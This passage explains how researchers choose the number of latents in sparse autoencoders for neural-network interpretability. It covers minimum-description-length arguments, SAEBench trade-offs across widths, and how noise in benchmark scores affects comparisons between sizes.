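Ayonrinde and colleagues used the criterion to choose a size for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. All the candidates had the same error on new images. Latents looked like whole digits from the dataset in the widest dictionaries and like small fragments in the narrowest. A size in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but nobody knows the correct features of handwriting, and these SAEs described images, not a network's activations. For GPT-2, they compared one existing SAE with the extremes, which doesn't show that 25,000 latents is the best number.

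The strongest case for a natural size comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment on artificial data, cited by Ayonrinde and colleagues, in which a related measure of information had a visible "bounce" at the correct number of features. In a real network, the selected size could change with the acceptable error, the precision of the strengths and the code. A size that gives the shortest description under one set of these choices is a useful compromise. If the same size did so over a wide range of choices, it would be a candidate for a canonical size, though the latents could still differ between seeds.

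### Choosing a width for a task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. For example, one broad latent may work better than eleven narrow ones for removing everything a model represents about San Francisco, but finding a latent for Alcatraz requires a dictionary wide enough to include one.

Results on SAEBench, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, support this. Shi and colleagues report that widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for all seven types of SAE, but worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka. Choosing a single best width would require deciding how much each test matters, and SAEBench reports the scores separately by design.

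Testing SAEs on the task itself can also reveal differences that the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity miss. On models trained to play board games, SAEs with 8,192 latents identified properties of the board better than SAEs with 4,096, although those measures did not distinguish the two.

However, small differences between widths may be noise. An audit of six SAEBench tests found that some scores vary by less than 1% when researchers repeat the test on the same SAE, while one varies by 23%. As a rule of thumb, a difference between two single results is reliable only if it is at least about four times the variation between repeats of the test. Choosing a width for a task therefore takes repeated tests, and preferably more than one training seed per width, since a new seed also changes the latents.
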